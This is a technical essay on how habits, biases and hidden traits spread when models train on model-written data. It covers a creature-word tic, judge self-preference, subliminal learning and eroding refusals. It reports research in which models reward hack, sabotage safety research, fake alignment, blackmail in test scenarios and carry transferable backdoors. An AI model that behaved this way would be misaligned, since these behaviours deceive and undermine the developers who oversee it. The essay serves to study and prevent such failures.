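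Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found them especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose prompt called for a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained some of this, but not why mentions of goblins became more common from one release to the next. OpenAI compared answers from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

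OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

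### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured the reward's preference directly, but the 76.2% figure shows how often the preference appeared, not how strong it was. The comparison also doesn't establish which feature of the answers raised their scores, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Rescoring the same answers with the creatures edited out would show whether the creatures themselves made the difference. OpenAI also doesn't explain why this reward came to favour creatures in particular.

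OpenAI also measured how often the model mentioned the word during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 3% to 9% of answers with the prompt, they might rise from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. We would expect this if training made the word more likely everywhere, rather than only in playful conversations. The spread happened during RL, so it did not depend on anyone reusing the model's answers as training data.

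OpenAI inferred the role of reuse. In its explanation, the model wrote more answers with goblins, some of those answers became SFT data, and training on them strengthened the habit. The words were in GPT-5.5's data, but OpenAI gives no count and does not report training a model without those examples. GPT-5.5 may also have picked up the habit in its own RL, if that RL still used the faulty reward. The feedback loop is plausible because SFT teaches a model to reproduce its examples, but how much it contributed is unknown.

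### How fast a habit can grow

Let $p_r$ be the share of answers that show a habit after $r$ rounds, and suppose the habit makes an answer $s$ times as likely to be kept. If the next model reproduces the kept answers exactly, the odds of the habit multiply by $s$ in each round:

$$\frac{p_{r+1}}{1-p_{r+1}}=s\,\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$$

With $s=2$, a habit that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches 6.0% after six rounds and 51% after ten. After three rounds it appears in only 0.8% of answers, so someone who reads 100 answers has a 45% chance of missing it.

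A modest preference in the judge can produce $s=2$. If a team keeps the best of ten answers and the scores follow a normal distribution, a rare habit needs to add only half a standard deviation to an answer's score. Adding a quarter of a standard deviation gives $s$ of about 1.44, which would take the habit from 0.1% to 0.9% in six rounds. In the selection model of Ferbach and colleagues, keeping one of $K$ answers can make an answer at most $K$ times as likely in a single round. Repeat factors multiply the odds further, as in the earlier example of answers that restate the question.

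Fresh data slow the growth. Suppose a share $m$ of each training set comes from a source that still shows the habit at its original rate, $p_0$. Then

$$p_{r+1}=m\,p_0+(1-m)\,\frac{s\,p_r}{1+(s-1)p_r}$$

While the habit is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so

$$p_{r+1}\approx m\,p_0+(1-m)s\,p_r$$

Each round therefore multiplies the existing habit by $(1-m)s$ and adds a small constant. The habit grows exponentially only if $(1-m)s$ is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, the habit levels off near $mp_0/(1-(1-m)s)$. For $s=2$ and a starting rate of 0.1%:

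| Fresh data | $(1-m)s$ | Habit after six rounds | Habit in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.40% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.25% | 0.30% |

Even with 60% fresh data, the habit ends up three times as common as at the start. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes the general case of this limitation, in which real data stabilize the process but selection still moves the model away from that data.

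New answers from last round's model do not count as fresh here, even if the prompts are new, because they already show the habit at its higher rate. Answers from an outside model count as fresh only if that model does not have the habit.

The calculation covers only selection. In OpenAI's case, RL also made goblins more common within a single run, so the habit could have spread even if $(1-m)s$ had been below 1 in the SFT data. A real judge also changes between rounds, which can raise or lower $s$.

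### Emojis, apologies and longer answers

Meta dealt with similar habits in Llama 3 by removing or editing examples with too many emojis and rebalancing those with apologies. In later rounds, it also used system prompts to specify the tone, style or format of the answers the generator produced for rejection sampling. Meta published no counts to compare with the calculation, and it is unclear whether the habits came from the annotators, the reward model or the generator.

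Length is easier to track. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a version of Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt, graded them itself, and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. Over three versions, the average length of its answers rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

Some of the extra length may have been useful. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they also preferred the later versions. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. A team that checked only the judge's accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed that the answers had more than doubled in length.

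A rewarded habit can also spread when a separate reward model judges the answers, as in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). By the third iteration of ordinary DPO, the answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, and some repeated themselves pointlessly. The win rate was much lower once the benchmark corrected for length. Adding a length penalty to the training objective largely prevented the growth in length.

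Newer judges also tend to rank long answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in a list of eight, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. Some of the longer answers may have been better, since completeness was one of the grading criteria.

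### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also favour a whole way of writing. If it favours text from its own model family, it rewards many small habits at once, including some that nobody has thought to measure.

To measure a judge model's bias toward its own family, it helps to compare how different judges rate the same family's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,312 judgements from four families of open models. They found a bias of 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. When they instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the weakest.

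Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but that does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

With few controls, an answer's odds of winning were about 1.3 times as high if it came from the judge's family. Suppose half of a team's candidates come from that family, the team picks each winner from a large number of candidates, and the odds multiply by 1.3 in every round. The family's style would then make up 57% of the data after one round and 83% after six. With only two candidates per prompt, it would make up 53% after the first round.

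In the medical rankings, all eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers were shown without their writers' names, and adding the names made the bias slightly smaller. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this figure includes each judge's own answers, so it does not isolate a preference for other models in the family. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not show which judges were closest to expert opinion.

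Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or passing a particular test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the answer was their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may well misread it again when checking the code, which is a likelier explanation for the GPT-5 result than taste.

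Other results are mixed. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, controlled for human ratings and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs and those of models in their families, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference and Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families and a Qwen judge did the opposite. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also corrected for human ratings and found no significant preference for any of three model families. The bias is therefore common but not universal, so a team has to measure it for the judge it uses.

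Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, come closest to testing what happens over successive rounds. They trained copies of Mistral-7B on 30,000 answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both models judge the copies. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student, the copy trained on its answers, exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If a judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

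| How the student learned | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| SFT on answers from an earlier student, same prompts | 19.3% |
| SFT on answers from an earlier student, different prompts | 22.3% |
| DPO on the judge's preferences | 5.2% |

The preference barely weakened with an extra model between the judge and the final student, so whatever the judges liked had survived two rounds of copying. The preference also grew with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. But the effect depended on the pair of models and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

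Style explains part of this. In a separate test, another model rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic features but keep the meaning, and the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor test for inherited style.

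### Which remedies work

Teams can change the reward, filter the data, cap a phrase or give the finished model an instruction. The calculation shows how the first two differ. Suppose a habit has reached 6% with $s=2$, and the team makes one of these changes for the next six rounds:

| Change | Habit after six more rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Filter out 40% of affected answers | 16% |
| Make the reward neutral | 6.0% |
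| Make the reward neutral and add 20% fresh data | 1.7% |
| Filter out 90% of affected answers | less than 0.001% |

**Changing the reward** addresses the cause, but making the reward neutral only stops the habit from growing. The model still shows the habit at the old rate, and so does the next model trained on its answers. OpenAI therefore had good reason to filter its data as well as remove the reward. A penalty can reduce a habit, but if the length penalty is too strong, it also lowers the reward for answers that need to be long.

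Li and colleagues used answers with human labels to test several corrections for a judge's bias toward its own model family. Telling the judge about the bias in its prompt did not reduce it, and neither did paraphrasing the answers. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families also reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it.

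**Filtering** works even if nobody has found the cause, but it has to remove half of the affected answers to offset $s=2$, and more than half to make the habit shrink. A filter for the word "goblin" misses answers that mention raccoons, while a filter for all animals also deletes answers where a frog is relevant. Filtering also doesn't stop a reward from bringing the habit back during RL. Editing the phrase out, as Meta did with some examples, at least keeps the rest of the answer and its prompt.

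**Capping a phrase** suits expressions that are sometimes appropriate, such as apologies. A 1% cap limits the phrase to at most 1% of the SFT examples, however highly the judge rates it. But the examples that remain can be ones where the phrase is unnecessary. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of repetitive language in current models, recommends counting how often a phrase appears and, separately, how often people find it unnecessary. The review also found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer's fix has worked.

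**An instruction at deployment** is the fastest remedy and the easiest to undo. OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove it. The habit is still in the weights, so it can return wherever the instruction is missing, including when the model generates training data.

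The same kind of instruction is more useful during data generation. Meta's system prompts for rejection sampling changed the style of the answers that Llama 3 was then trained on, so the effect could last after the prompt was removed. Such a prompt could suppress a known habit before it reaches the SFT data, though the judge might still favour the few answers that show the habit.

No published experiment compares all these remedies on one model. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, and it does not report mention rates for a model trained entirely after both changes.

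## Safety behaviour and hidden traits passed on through generated data

Mentions of goblins are easy to find by searching for the word, but a weaker tendency to refuse dangerous requests or a stronger tendency to cheat on tests can be invisible in the training data. Experiments show that both can arise when models train on model-written data. However, most of these experiments cover a single step from teacher to student or one continuous run of self-training. There seems to be no published, controlled measurement of safety over several production rounds.

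### How unrelated data can carry a trait

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student through data that have no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work with the same basic design:

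1. The researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, through a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuning.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. A fresh copy of the teacher's original model trains on these answers. The researchers then ask it, for example, to name its favourite animal.

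The control is a student model trained on numbers from a model without the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student through code and written reasoning as well as numbers. In some of their experiments, the trait was misalignment instead of a preference for an animal.

The replication confirmed the effect, which was sometimes very large. When the trait was a preference for Donald Trump, about 78% of a Qwen2.5-7B student's answers named Trump, compared with 0.06% of the control's. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's number sequences from the control's. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that had a preference for those animals. Transfer was also weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from Mistral.

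*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same effect for abilities. After training on a teacher's unrelated outputs, a student model counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, up from 27.3%. The paper also reports that a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, transferred through number sequences.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait. A simplified version of the argument shows where the shared start comes in. Let the teacher take one small training step from weights $\theta_0$ to reduce a loss $L$ that measures the trait:

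$$\theta_T=\theta_0-\varepsilon\nabla L$$

The student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some unrelated data. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on those data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(\theta_T-\theta_0)$, so with squared error the student's step is

$$\theta_S-\theta_0\approx\eta J^{\top}J(\theta_T-\theta_0)=-\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\,\nabla L$$

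The effect on the trait's loss is then

$$\Delta L\approx\nabla L\cdot(\theta_S-\theta_0)=-\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\nabla L\rVert^2\le 0$$

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves towards the trait or does not move at all, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs no longer has this form, and the step could move the student towards the trait or away from it.

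The result does not establish the size of the effect, which can be zero. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the result also covers only the first training step, while real training takes many. The calculation above also does not cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because that teacher's weights have not changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that could apply to both kinds of teacher. Under this explanation, the trait shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, and the student learns a similar shift because this helps it predict the teacher's outputs.

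### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

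The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt but only 12.9% under an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

This is reassuring for developers who train all the weights in their main SFT runs. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. The open-model experiments also used small models and short runs, so transfer might still occur in a much longer run with full fine-tuning.

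### Which rounds meet the condition

| Case | Relation between generator and new model | Shared starting model? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3, main model | Both come from the same pre-trained model | Yes |
| Nemotron-4, first iteration | Mixtral came from another developer | No |
| Nemotron-4, second iteration | The generator came from an earlier checkpoint of the same pre-training run | Nearly |
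| Small Llama 3 models learning from a larger one | The models have different sizes and weights | No |
| MOPD | Specialists and student come from the same SFT checkpoint | Yes |

Restarting from the pre-trained model offers no protection here because it gives the new model the same starting point as its generator. Multi-teacher distillation may be more exposed than SFT because the student learns from the specialists' token probabilities, which contain more information than sampled text. In one *Beyond Owls* experiment, significant transfer required those probabilities.

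The judge can also pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained students only on their own outputs, scored by a judge with a hidden trait. Some students still picked up the trait, and the transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between that judge and another. A team therefore needs to know its judge's traits even when the student writes all its own answers.

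Unlike random numbers, the ordinary answers in production data can show a trait openly or in a mild form that a filter misses, so developers don't need subliminal learning to explain every inherited trait.

### Why deleting the bad examples can fail

A 2026 post from Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pre-training combined with SFT, not from RL. In a follow-up post, the company's interpretability team examined why filtering the SFT data, the natural remedy, often works badly.

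The team trained a student model, the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash, on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which teacher model wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the student blackmailed people in a contrived test scenario and expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own dataset, and the student's scores also followed the teacher's when Kimi or GLM wrote the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, so the team counts this as evidence against subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

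About 5% of the prompts led to role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the blackmail. Deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect. The same was true of date confusion and the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned a date.

A likely reason is that deletion leaves the student with no example of what to do in those situations, so it falls back on the style of the teacher's other answers. A replacement gives it a different example to learn from. Teams that find a bad behaviour in their data should consider rewriting the affected answers, preferably with a model that does not share the behaviour. They may also need to look beyond explicit examples, since few people would think to check role-play data when trying to prevent blackmail.

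### Whether traits build up over rounds

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues extended the number experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on numbers it generated, and had each copy generate the numbers used to train the next.

| Generation | Answers that mentioned owls |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% |
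| 1 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 21.1% |

The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per generation, so the trait lasted a long time but did not grow. These results come from conditions that favour transfer, because the team used LoRA throughout and chose two of its three teachers for how many of their answers passed the number filter.

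The trait was also partly hidden. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted towards those of the original teachers. When a student's shift was added to the untreated model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait if its prompts differ from those used in training.

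Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven visible traits, including flattery, hopelessness and misalignment. They gave each trait to a model, then in each cycle trained a new copy of the original model on text from the latest one. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most traits faded or stayed constant, in one case for 20 cycles. When the models wrote documents instead of chat answers, traits rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale after four or more cycles in only 12 of 270 trials.

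The exceptions were sensitive to the amount of training data. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished when it had learned from 26. In the document experiments, misalignment grew in Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. Models whose traits grew also tended to write less coherently, and some eventually produced little but emojis.

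DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and continued training from the latest weights. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive style grew in most of these runs. When they restarted each cycle from the original model, the traits grew in only one setting, and that growth ended after the second cycle.

These results fit the earlier calculation for habits. Unselected SFT data give the trait no advantage ($s=1$), so there is no reason to expect it to grow. The DPO pairs favour the latest model's traits by design. In production, a judge could give a trait the same advantage. If a round retains 90% of a rare trait, the judge only needs to be about 11% more likely to keep answers that show it to offset the loss. Roe and colleagues' findings therefore show that repetition alone is usually harmless, but they don't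 test repetition combined with biased selection.

### Refusals during self-training

Safety can also decline without a teacher that has a bad trait. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety declined in every model tested after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model learns by solving coding problems it writes itself. The team also trained two 7B models this way for 200 steps, measuring safety every ten steps, and found that the decline was gradual. An agent that learned to operate computers through a curriculum based on its own failures stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

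In the study's best-known result, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of collecting strategies from earlier tasks. Those strategies went into its prompt, and the weights of its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The result matters for agents that use such a memory when generating training data, but it is not evidence that repeated training halves refusals.

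Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured refusals over 500 steps of self-training. They used two methods, Absolute Zero and one called EVOL-RL, and tested the models on 520 harmful requests. With EVOL-RL, the results were:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

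Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to cause a further collapse, but their curves level off at around 70–75%, which gives little support for that prediction.

Neither result shows that self-generated data caused the decline. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data can also weaken refusals, so a fair test would include a control with the same amount of training on problems written by people. The runs also optimised only for solving tasks, whereas developers of assistants usually include safety data in each round. The 500 steps were one continuous run rather than 500 separate rounds.

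Two remedies in the same study suggest that the decline is avoidable. A reward model for safety reduced the loss but also reduced the gains in ability. The more successful method identified the 1.2–1.8% of internal features that contributed most to refusals and penalised training for changing them:

$$\text{objective}=\text{task objective}-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{original features}\,\|\,\text{current features}\big)$$

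Refusals stayed above 95%, even in a 5,000-step run on a larger Gemma model, and ability improved about as much as in unrestricted training. The paper gives two different values for the main setting of $\lambda$, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the result harder to reproduce. A large $\lambda$ makes the model refuse harmless requests more often. Liu and colleagues report only that these refusals stayed below 18% at $\lambda = 0.8$, which could still be far too many for a general assistant.

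### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also start behaving badly in other settings. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack during RL went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise that work in *Shallow Beliefs* and independently replicate its central finding.

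In one study, researchers used RL to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the system prompt hinted at both tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly all the time within 24 training steps. Those models also scored worse on tests of wider misconduct, such as whether a trading assistant would frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that did not learn to cheat showed no increase in misconduct, which suggests that the increase came from learning to cheat, not from RL in general.

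Adding a prompt that described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though not the cheating itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

Repeated rounds are risky because a model that has learned to cheat could write the next model's training examples. If the cheating model were misaligned more broadly, it might also influence those examples deliberately. The experiments above cover only RL within one model, so they don't show how much of the wider misbehaviour would pass to a successor.

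Removing reward hacks from training does not always prevent reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used perfect labels to screen out every answer that met its definition of a reward hack, but hacking still occurred in four of ten runs. An answer counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and also failed to solve the problem, so answers that overwrote the tests but solved the problem remained in training.

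Such a filter can even make RL favour cheating over honest work. Suppose a model solves half of its problems whether or not it overwrites the tests, and overwriting always produces a pass. Honest answers then earn the reward half the time. The filter removes the wrong answers that overwrite the tests, and the correct ones all earn the reward. After filtering, overwriting therefore has a higher average reward than honest work, even though every rewarded answer is correct.

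*Countdown-Code* (2026) had more success by removing all hacking examples before SFT, which kept hacking near zero throughout the RL that followed without reducing performance on the real task. The contrast suggests that a filter should target tampering with the tests, whether or not the final answer is right. Timing may also matter, because the SFT filter stopped the habit from forming before RL could reward it. A penalty for detected hacks also preserved performance on the real task, and it teaches the model to avoid hacking rather than only leaving out some examples of it.

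### Generated data can also improve conduct

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. The Anthropic team put models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests, and the team compared several kinds of generated training data:

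| Training data | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|
| Similar situations, filtered for acceptable behaviour | 15% |
| Similar situations, with answers written under a prompt that encouraged good reasoning | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the first row, every example showed acceptable behaviour, but training on them removed less than a third of the problem, which again shows the limits of filtering. The better examples also explained why the model behaved as it did.

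The advice data were the most efficient, at 3 million tokens compared with about 85 million for the third row. They were also the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to recognise the test. Training on situations similar to the test lowered the measured rate but did not improve results on broader audits as much.

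Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data itself, so a model's own text can improve its behaviour. But the process also brought in outside information, because Claude was given the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how it should behave) when it revised each answer. Without that revision, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than before training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later RL, and alignment kept improving during that stage. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether good behaviour persists through further training, but it covers successive stages of one model's training, not several rounds of data generation.

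Other attempts have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping to prevent the wider misbehaviour that reward hacking can lead to. The model endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to reward hack, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. They also cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that the benefits of similar training often did not survive later post-training. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. Anthropic's documents may have worked better because they did not have to reverse a model's judgement that something was bad.

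Anthropic also reports that Claude models since Opus 4.5 have been substantially better aligned than earlier ones. This is evidence that safety need not decline from one production model to the next, even when models write much of the training data. But Anthropic changed its data, RL environments and rewards over the same period, so the trend does not show what would have happened if it had repeated the same process.

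## Judging whether to accept a round, go back or stop

An accepted checkpoint usually writes much of the next round's data and often grades it too, so a mistaken acceptance can damage several later models. A team can reach the decision in six steps:

1. Before training, freeze the test prompts, sampling settings and scoring code, and write down how large a loss in each ability is acceptable.
2. Run the new checkpoint, the previous one and an anchor checkpoint (a fixed older model) on the same tests with the same software.
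3. Compare the models question by question, separately for each ability.
4. Run safety tests, count phrases and measure how varied the answers are.
5. Have people read a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.
6. Choose one of the actions below.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The targeted abilities improve, and all other results stay within their limits against both older models | Accept |
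| An ability falls because of a specific fault in the new data | Repair the data and repeat the round from the same starting weights |
| A loss exceeds its limit and nobody knows why, or test material has reached the weights | Roll back to a checkpoint from before the problem |
| Two rounds in a row bring no measurable gain on fresh questions | Stop |
| The results are too noisy to tell | Test on more questions before deciding |

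Waiting for two rounds without a gain before stopping is a rule of thumb. Gains tend to level off after a few rounds, and a second attempt lets the team try different data.

*ABot-ER* froze each test's prompt text, decoding mode, output parser and scorer, and identified the package by a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the package does. After any change, it did not compare new scores with old ones until the models had been retested under the same version.

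### Why the anchor matters

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly. The 95% margin for the difference between two independent runs at that accuracy is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx5.0\text{ percentage points}$$

If the model loses one point per round, a comparison with the previous checkpoint will flag the loss only about 6% of the time. After six rounds, accuracy is down to 74%, and the six-point gap to the anchor is larger than the margin. A single comparison with the anchor would still flag the loss only about 60% of the time, because the measured gap varies and can fall below the margin.

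The anchor would be necessary even with perfect measurements. If the team allows each round to lose one point against the previous model, six accepted rounds can lose six points in total. Also limiting the loss against the anchor to two points would stop this decline in the third round.

A good anchor is a model that people have already examined closely, such as the last public release. The team has to keep the anchor's weights as well as its scores, so they can retest it whenever a test changes.

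### Comparing answers to the same questions

The five-point margin treats the two runs as unrelated, although both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison ignores the questions on which they agree. If only the old model is right on $b$ questions and only the new one on $c$, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\frac{c-b}{N},\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

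For example, suppose that out of 500 questions, the new model misses 28 that the old one got right and gets 12 right that the old one missed. Accuracy drops by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The unpaired comparison would not have detected this drop. The 28 newly missed questions are a good place to start looking for the cause.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For 500 questions at 80% accuracy, that gives a margin of about 3.5 points. Averaging several answers per question reduces the margin, because much of the noise comes from models answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison of typical models near 50% accuracy can detect a difference as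 small as 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. After code SFT, Nemotron-4's HumanEval score never changed by more than 5 points from one stage to the next.

A result of "no significant fall" is weak evidence when the test has few questions. A stricter rule accepts a checkpoint only if the data rule out a loss larger than a set limit. With a two-point limit, a one-sided 95% test and Wang's estimate of the noise, an unchanged model would pass this rule only about 30% of the time on 500 questions, and would need about 2,500 questions to pass 80% of the time.

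Testing the same model twice is a simple way to check the procedure for accepting or rejecting a round. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) did this with an unchanged agent on 20 tasks, and in three cases the agent's success rate fell from 45% to 40%, from 60% to 45% and from 55% to 30%. A rule to roll back after any drop would have rejected the agent all three times.

Retraining also adds noise. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the output of short Lua programs. The model wrote the programs itself, and a Lua interpreter supplied the correct answers. Schröder then repeated four training runs on the same data with different random seeds. For each pair of copies, the questions that only one copy answered correctly split 87 to 57, 70 to 56, 48 to 56 and 35 to 55. In a paired test, the first and last differences would be significant at the 5% level, in opposite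 directions, even though the data had not changed. A paired test can therefore show that one checkpoint is better than another, but a team needs several training runs to show that the new data made it better.

### Many tests over many rounds

With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx46\%$$

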